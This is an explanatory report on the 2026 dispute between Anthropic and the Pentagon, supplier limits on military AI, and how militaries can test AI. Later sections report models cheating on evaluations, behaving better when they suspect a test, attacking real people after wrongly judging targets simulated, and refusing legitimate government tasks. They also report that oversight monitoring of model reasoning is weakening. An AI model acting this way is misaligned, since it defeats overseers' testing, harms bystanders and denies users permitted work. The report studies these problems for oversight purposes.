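This also limits how far Anduril's method of learning from failure can be extended. The method works when failures are frequent, visible and cheap enough to repeat, as they are with a small drone on a test range. Nuclear early-warning software would provide almost no such failures to learn from, and it might run for years without trouble only because the conditions that would make it fail had not yet arisen.

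## Can a supplier limit how the military uses its AI?

A supplier can refuse to sell its AI to the military, or sell it with conditions. But in September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic for insisting that the military not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

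### Google's exit from Project Maven

The best-known earlier dispute ended very differently. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which at the time analysed drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers without punishing Google, and Palantir later became the lead contractor.

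Others therefore continued the work after Google withdrew. A company's managers can also drop its own promise whenever they want, and Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. In May 2026 it was one of the eight companies that agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

Google was also easier for the military to lose, because it left when its contract ended, while Maven was still new. Anthropic wanted to remain a supplier and keep its conditions, and by 2026 the military was using Claude inside Maven.

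### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Claude was the first advanced general model on the government's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

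In the autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform for all Pentagon staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

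Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that rule would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write advertisements for its shops.

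Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems. The order also applied to contractors' work for the Pentagon. The two sides were still negotiating, though. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its official letter, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

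### Two laws and two courts

The law firm Jones Walker explains that the Pentagon sent Anthropic two designation letters, each under a different law. Congress requires challenges under one of those laws, passed in 2018, to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
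|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Kind of harm | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required by this law | Required first, unless the need is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit only |
| Winner | Anthropic, 27 August | Pentagon, 25 September |

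Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the first designation, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

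In August, Lin's final ruling was against all three measures she had blocked. Government lawyers had already conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. But the second designation was still in force, so Michael could say, in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". Contractors still couldn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though the bootmaker could use it for its advertisements again.

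### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Pentagon's entire written case was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions had already been in place for two years, during which nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply chain risk and Anthropic had passed an 18-month security review. The public announcements also came before the formal risk assessment, and Lin thought this timing made little sense except as an attempt to make an example of the company.

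The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract term in private. Lin didn't believe this, partly because the government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If the government really feared that, a signed contract would not have reassured it.

She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. The company had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted, and learned the detailed reasons only after it sued. This mattered because the memo was wrong about how Claude works, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake.

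Finally, Lin decided that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She read the law as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. The law also requires the Pentagon to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but Hegseth's letters didn't explain this.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and hired another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

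### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, that there was "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a risk. Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas. The Pentagon was therefore unsure that Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

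The majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions about regulating AI. It also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. On who should weigh the dangers, Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" the balance (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

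The different laws explain part of the disagreement between the courts. Anthropic fits the term "any person" more easily than "an adversary", and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". But the courts also saw the same events differently. Lin described one refusal in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

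Lin's account of the motive is more convincing. Officials who expected sabotage would probably not have kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic. The majority has a stronger point about reliability, since a commander is in trouble if software refuses a task, whatever the supplier's motives. But this concern isn't specific to Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That is equally true of the models the Pentagon is buying instead, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other such models.

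Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach. According to Clearinghouse, her dissent argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", because arguing that Anthropic did would have supported the majority. If so, she and Lin reached the same conclusion under differently worded laws. The 2018 law lists sabotage and malicious functions before it mentions other manipulation, so a judge could reasonably read the whole list as covering hostile acts.

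### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice that the 2018 law requires.

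Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority was wrong to rely on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, because Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The technology trade association CCIA, which backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what could get them excluded.

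A week after the petition, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting a rehearing. They include Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, who all held senior posts under Democratic presidents, though the group describes itself as bipartisan. They argue that the Pentagon decided on the punishment before looking for a justification. They also say it never explained why it should be able to carry out mass domestic surveillance, or how lethal autonomous weapons fit with America's commitment to keep its military AI within international law (Vincent). They wrote that "no other court can revisit" the ruling, but the Supreme Court could.

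The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak grounds for a forecast, since appeals courts turn down most such requests.

### What did the other laboratories accept?

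OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract wording it published bars its models from directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, and Trump ordered it to produce a new version in June. If the new version required less human control, the contract would restrict the use of OpenAI's models less.

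Google, SpaceX and the other companies in the May 2026 agreements accepted the term "lawful operational use". It forbids nothing that the law doesn't already forbid, but a company could still refuse to help with a plainly illegal programme without breaking its contract.

| Kind of limit | Example | Can the Pentagon loosen it alone? | Can the supplier prevent a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful uses only | The May 2026 agreements | It can't change the law, but its own lawyers interpret it first | No |
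| Uses that Pentagon policy allows | OpenAI's published wording on autonomous weapons | Yes | Only if its technical safeguards catch the breach |
| Named uses barred outright | Anthropic's two conditions | No | No |
| Refusals built into the model | Claude's refusal to help make biological weapons | No, but it can buy another model | Often, but legitimate work may suffer |

In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. A technical safeguard that worked could do more than Anthropic's contract clause, because it could block a request as it was made. It would also be closer to what the D.C. Circuit held against Anthropic, namely a supplier's software blocking a government user's request.

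Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers had accepted looser terms. A company's agreement with the Pentagon therefore doesn't show that the people who build its models are comfortable with the terms.

### Can a supplier let the military down in wartime?

The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during an operation. A government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told Judge Lin that the company might object to a mission and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

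The evidence in Lin's case was that once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't see what users ask it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Anthropic's own executives gave this account, but the government didn't dispute it. The Pentagon was also auditing its Anthropic software for tampering, and its lawyers didn't claim to have found any.

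The government then fell back on the argument that Anthropic could hide a flaw in a future model. That is possible in principle, but any supplier could do the same, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

A more ordinary danger is that a model refuses a legitimate request because of its training, without the supplier doing anything during the war. Suppose staff at a missile-warning centre ask a model to estimate casualties from an incoming strike, and it declines because the question resembles attack planning. They may lose several minutes they can't spare. The Pentagon could reduce this danger by testing for refusals and keeping a second model ready. Banning one supplier does much less, because other laboratories also train their models to refuse some requests.

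Michael's strongest example was his claim that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of their limits. That would be absurd with a missile ten minutes away, but the limits were only contract terms. An officer could have used Claude at once and left the lawyers to argue later. Hegseth's claim that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over operations was therefore greatly exaggerated.

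The same fact weakens Anthropic's side of the argument. A company that can't see how the military uses its model won't know if the military breaks its conditions. Anthropic's two limits depended on the Pentagon's honesty or on somebody leaking the truth.

### Is lawful use safe enough?

Anthropic's main concern about autonomous weapons was that Claude would make mistakes. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing "how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing its military expertise. A promise of lawful use doesn't address this concern, because American policy allows autonomous weapons and the military could lawfully use a model that wasn't reliable enough in one. The officials who review such weapons may know less than the developer about how the model fails.

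Anthropic objected to surveillance for a different reason. It thought that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible and that existing law wasn't written for them. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location data from phone apps. A human analyst could use the data to follow a few dozen people, but a model could build a profile of everyone in it. Congress would never have decided whether to allow that.

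Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, Anthropic's conditions would have restricted the military very little. The Pentagon may have refused them because it didn't want a supplier to set any rules. But when a government won't put a promise in a contract, the supplier has reason to doubt it.

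Anthropic also had moral reasons, saying that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The Pentagon can test a claim about reliability, and the claim may stop being true when a better model comes out, but no test will settle a moral disagreement.

### Who should set the limits?

The case for leaving limits to the president and the defence secretary is that they answer to voters, see secret intelligence and bear the blame if a war goes badly. Private rules could also confuse soldiers. If four companies supply models under four sets of conditions, a staff officer would have to know which model may help with which task. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon, argues that the military can't accept such uncertainty from a supplier it depends on (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).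 The weakness of this view is that the president and the defence secretary would be setting the limits on their own power. The 27 February posts also show how quickly an administration can act in anger.

Congress can avoid that problem by passing a law, which would apply to every supplier, including those reluctant to raise awkward questions, and would remain in force after a change of president or chief executive. Congress also has democratic authority that Amodei lacks. It has already written human control of nuclear launches into law, so it could legislate on AI surveillance too. But lawmakers are slow, and they can't easily regulate classified uses that they know little about. In this dispute, they left the two sides to argue over contract wording.

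Courts can force a government to give its reasons. Lin's court required evidence for the government's claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off, which no general or senator had managed to do, and the government could not support it. Judges are much less useful for supervising operations, because somebody has to sue first and a ruling may come months after the damage. They also tend to defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did.

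A supplier knows its product best, and it can state the product's limits without taking control of the buyer's operations, just as a crane maker can say its crane lifts ten tonnes without running the building site. A company should also be free to refuse work it thinks is wrong, and its refusal may be the only early obstacle to an illegal secret programme. But nobody elected Amodei, and a company can change its principles when they become expensive, as Google did. When several suppliers compete, one company's refusal may only send the work to a less careful rival.

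The best answer probably depends on the limit. Suppliers should state what their models can't do reliably, and the military should have to respond to that evidence in writing before it goes ahead. Congress should decide limits on surveillance, because they concern citizens' rights rather than product quality. The government should make decisions about particular operations, and a company that can't accept this should leave, with enough notice for the military to replace it. Lawfare takes a similar view of the dispute. It accepts that there were real questions about Claude's reliability for the government but finds serious legal problems in how Hegseth and Trump responded.

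Punishing a supplier for speaking up also makes military AI less safe. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Suppose another company discovers that its model misreads radar data when an enemy is jamming it. If the company thinks a public warning has a 5 per cent chance of costing it $2 billion, the expected cost is $100 million, and it may decide to keep quiet. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns, as if this counted in their favour. It might mean that their models were better, or that they were less willing to talk about the faults.

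## How can a military check AI that it buys?

A military can't count on suppliers to disclose faults in their models, so it has to look for them itself. It can run trials, bring in outside specialists and write inspection rights into the contract. These checks work fairly well for software that makes frequent, visible errors, such as a program that recognises tanks, but much less well for nuclear warning, where the errors that matter may be too rare to appear in any test the military can practically run.

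### How many trials are enough?

If a program fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that p is below roughly 3/n, the value at which that chance is 5 per cent. So 300 clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, and testers need about 3,000 to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. If the program fails once, they need about 4,700 trials in all to support the same claim.

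Running 3,000 recorded images through a program might take minutes, but flying a drone 3,000 times at ten flights a day takes 300 days. If the supplier replaces the model after a month, the testers will have finished a tenth of the flights. They can reuse their earlier results if the update changed only the map display. But retraining a language model to improve its Arabic may also change its advice on escalation, so they can't assume the rest of the model stayed the same.

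The trials also have to resemble war. Suppose enemy jamming affects 1 per cent of wartime cases and the software fails in half of them. Its wartime failure rate is then at least 1 in 200, five times the testers' limit, yet it could pass every trial on a range without jamming. The testers also cannot count 3,000 pictures of the same 30 lorries as 3,000 independent trials. If software that recognises one picture of a lorry recognises every other picture of that lorry, the testers have only 30 independent trials and can claim only a failure rate below about 1 in 10.

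Opponents make testing harder because they can change the conditions in which the software has to work. If an enemy discovers a paint pattern that hides lorries from the software, it will paint every lorry, and a failure rate measured on ordinary lorries will be a poor guide to how often the software fails in war. The military can pay specialists to look for such tricks first, but if they find none, there may still be some they missed.

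The earlier example of a nuclear warning system assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any day. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Testers could run the software on old satellite recordings, but ten years of recordings would support only a claim that the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 1,200 a day. The recordings also couldn't show whether the software would detect a real attack.

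General-purpose models can also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it, without having the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a planning model might mark supplies as delivered in a simulator without moving any lorries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability tests. Testers therefore need to check how a model succeeded as well as how often.

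### Which checks does the Pentagon have?

Operational testing is the main American check on whether a weapon works for ordinary troops. After Hegseth's 2025 cuts to the office that oversees it, retired military leaders warned that weapons might fail more often in battle (Toh and Gledhill, 2025, *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*). The Senate's version of that year's defence policy bill also proposed an alternative route that would rely substantially on companies to test their own products and blur the line between developmental and operational testing.

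Toh and Gledhill want to keep developmental and operational testing separate. Developmental tests help officials decide early whether to abandon a design, while operational testers need enough time to look for hacking risks and gaps in the training data. This is a good argument against letting suppliers assess themselves. But a single trial at the end of development suits software badly, because the supplier may have changed the model by the time the testers report. Government testers could work alongside developers throughout and still be independent, provided the programme's managers don't control the testers' careers or conclusions.

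Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons. It also requires new testing when a weapon's behaviour changes, including through machine learning. The senior review does not cover software that advises a person, such as a chatbot that reports on a ship's cargo or a program that suggests targets to an officer, although either could lead to an attack.

Before software goes onto a military network, an official has to accept its security risks. This check caught the faults in the Army's battlefield network. But it mainly covers who can get into a system and what they can see or change, so a chatbot that passes can still give wrong answers.

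Cost and pricing data do more to protect the budget than to protect soldiers. In 1962 suppliers had to certify their costs on contracts above $100,000. The threshold had risen to $2 million by 2025, and both the House and Senate bills that year would have raised it to $10 million. Toh and Gledhill report that TransDigm, which sells spare parts, arranged for 95 per cent of its military contracts over two and a half years to fall below the threshold. The inspector general found $20.8 million in excess profits. Labour cost data could also help testers by showing how many hours a supplier charged for testing its software, but the exemption for commercial products often keeps such details from the government.

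### What auditors found in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 GAO tracked the growth of other transaction agreements. Its 2026 reports looked more closely at how officials oversee the AI itself.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making its AI safe and trustworthy. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The office that oversees responsible use had then filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That is 126 uses per staff member. The office doesn't have to test every system itself, but three people can't do much to check whether others have tested them.

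GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four respondents said none of their requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the software's output (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Ten selected cases don't show how common these gaps are among the other 368, and software can be reliable even if nobody wrote the right requirement. But a unit that doesn't monitor its software may not notice when an update makes it worse.

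GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that federal agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. The auditors reviewed 13 purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and recommended that each agency require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically. All four agreed. Until they do this, one office may buy a system without knowing that another has already found faults in it.

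GAO can recommend changes but can't stop a purchase. In October it suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI, which implies that asking the Pentagon had not been enough.

### Do AI suppliers get an easier standard?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that militaries are accepting weaker evidence for AI than engineers require for nuclear power and other safety-critical systems. Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped develop modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, and the public and its representatives should then decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now both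 estimate the risk and decide how much is acceptable, and that they use fear of China to justify accepting more.

Khlaaf and West also object to how laboratories use engineering terms such as "safety case". A safety case is normally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Some laboratories use the term for much broader claims, for example that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a maximum acceptable probability. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. They argue that a model's score on general puzzles is not evidence that it can choose a target.

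Engineers often express the standard they want as a Safety Integrity Level, which limits how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it. The first two columns below come from Khlaaf and West, and the third applies the 3/n rule to the highest failure rate each level permits.

| Level | Permitted failures when needed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
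| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

Engineers usually reach the highest levels of reliability by combining trials with simple designs, backups and analysis of how each part could fail. They can trace far less in a large neural network, so its buyer has to rely more on trials. If the AI gives general advice, the buyer may not even know what to count as a failure. Experts would agree that a missed missile is a failure, but they might disagree about whether a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike is one.

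Combining AI systems can make errors accumulate. If software translates an intercepted call, identifies the speaker and estimates how many civilians are nearby, and each step is independently right 95 per cent of the time, all three are right only 86 per cent of the time. Khlaaf and West describe an Israeli program that estimated the number of civilians from mobile phone data but did not account for switched-off phones or children without phones, an error that even a perfect translation would not have corrected.

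Current models often handle problems outside their training data well, so Khlaaf and West go too far when they say neural networks can't solve them. But a military can't predict which unfamiliar problems a model will get wrong. Khlaaf and West also reject human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This makes sense for a missile-warning system, but less sense for software that checks target records, where the alternative may be the tired staff and old database that failed in Minab.

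The main reply to Khlaaf and West is that delay also kills people. Since 1990 the Pentagon's most expensive programmes have wasted billions of dollars while often failing to deliver a usable weapon, according to GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026). Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a group of bases, and new software would halve that. Testing the software for another six months before using it would lead to about six more deaths. If the testing had a one in five chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill ten people, it would save two lives on average. In this case, the commander should use the software now and keep testing it.

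Nuclear warning is different because satellites, radars and trained officers already provide it. Waiting six months for better software does little harm, while a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error that kills ten million people means 100 expected deaths.

Delay can also weaken deterrence if a rival expects to win before new weapons arrive. But a weapon that fails in public doesn't deter anyone, and Khlaaf and West think hasty adoption could put the United States at a disadvantage by giving China more ways to attack American systems. They quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, as saying that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities". Even if delay weakens deterrence, their best point still holds, which is that someone who answers to the public should decide how much risk to accept for each use, and should do so before a supplier shows what its product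 can achieve.

### Can a military rely on a laboratory's safety report?

Some laboratories publish long assessments of their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) as low, up from very low in the previous report. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, which the company hadn't noticed at the time, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A company has little reason to invent bad news about itself, so a buyer can give such admissions more weight than reassurances.

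METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

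The reviewers' main reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve, which is awkward for a military that wants the most capable model it can get.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic before. It concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support the claim that the risk from automated research was very low (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). In its review of the August report, METR agreed that this risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

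The reviewers also depended on what Anthropic chose to allow. For the October review, they worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Anthropic then gave six METR staff equipment, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk team, and gave up any veto over their risk analysis (Akinai 2026, in Japanese for Nihon Jiji Shimbun). But it kept the right to remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusion but can't check most of the reasoning behind it.

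AI laboratories' safety reports would be incomplete evidence for a military even if they were accurate. They mostly cover disasters, such as a model undermining its developer's control, rather than performance on practical tasks such as interpreting a ship's manifest. The Pentagon may also be using an adapted version of the model on a classified network. METR's agreement with an earlier Anthropic report rested partly on weeks of uneventful public use, which doesn't test how a model performs under jamming or during a nuclear alert.

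The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the problem goes beyond any one company. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and they struggle to tell whether training has taught models to behave well or only to do well on the tests (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

### Models that suspect a test

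AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release testing, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment. Suppose testers run 3,000 trials without seeing a failure, but the model suspects a test in 96 per cent of them and behaves better as a result. Only the other 120 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40.

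This is a worst case. A model that suspects a test may still behave normally, and the 96 per cent comes from alignment tests, not military exercises. A simple program that finds tanks in photographs doesn't reason about tests. But the problem has come up in testing. When two earlier Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, AISI said it couldn't rule out that they had behaved well because they knew they were in a test. Anthropic's report lists the same limitation.

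Mistaking a real situation for a test may be more dangerous in war than the opposite mistake. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A military model that mistook a real crisis for an exercise might recommend an action it would otherwise avoid.

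Testers can make exercises more realistic, but a model may still notice small differences from real use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings. Unlike a buyer who has only a chat window, they could then look for signs that the model suspects a test even if it doesn't say so, or change its internal activity during a test to see whether it behaves differently.

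### What should the contract require?

The military first needs the right to test what it has bought. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports companies' advice that buyers of AI should consider intellectual property and data rights when they negotiate a contract. The Pentagon needs the right to keep its own data in a form other software can read, to run tests without asking permission, and to go back to an earlier version if an update performs badly. It doesn't need to own a laboratory's model outright, which would be very expensive if the laboratory agreed at all. Those three rights would do most to reduce vendor lock-in, but they won't help much if the government has nobody qualified to use them.

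An independent evaluation helps only if the supplier can't choose what evidence the evaluators see and the evaluators report to someone who can stop the purchase. The Pentagon is in a stronger position than METR to demand this because it is paying the supplier. It could give evaluators security clearances so that their report could include a company's commercial secrets. Evaluating every office chatbot in depth would waste the time of scarce specialists, so the military should begin with models whose output could reach a nuclear briefing or a targeting officer.

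The contract should also require logs. For the report on the Chinese ship, a useful log would have stored the analyst's question, the documents the chatbot used, its answer and the model version. The log shouldn't rely on the model's own explanation. Developers often use a second model to monitor the first one's actions and written reasoning, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Logs can't prevent the first mistake unless someone reads them in time.

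Reporting incidents to the supplier matters more for military AI than for most software, because a supplier such as Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses its models. A contract could require each side to tell the other about serious errors within, say, 72 hours, and the military to warn other units that use the same model. Secrecy would limit the details they could share, but the military could, for example, report that a model had listed cargo that didn't exist without identifying the ship.

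Liability is a limited remedy. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military supplier can often escape claims for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. The last condition encourages suppliers to disclose known dangers, but it can also discourage them from looking for others. No firm could pay for the damage from a nuclear war anyway. Withholding money from a supplier whose product fails an independent test is more practical. If failing would lose the supplier $20 million, and rushing raises its chance of failure by 30 percentage points, rushing costs it $6 million on average. The supplier then has reason to take more time if rushing would save less than that.

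A second supplier gives the military an alternative and another model to compare with the first. If two models are each wrong once in 100 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. But if a tenth of their errors have a shared cause, such as the same misleading text in their training data, both will be wrong in about one case in 1,000. A second model also needs its own 3,000 trials. The extra testing is worthwhile for software that might misidentify a missile launcher, provided that officers see when the two models disagree and have another source to consult.
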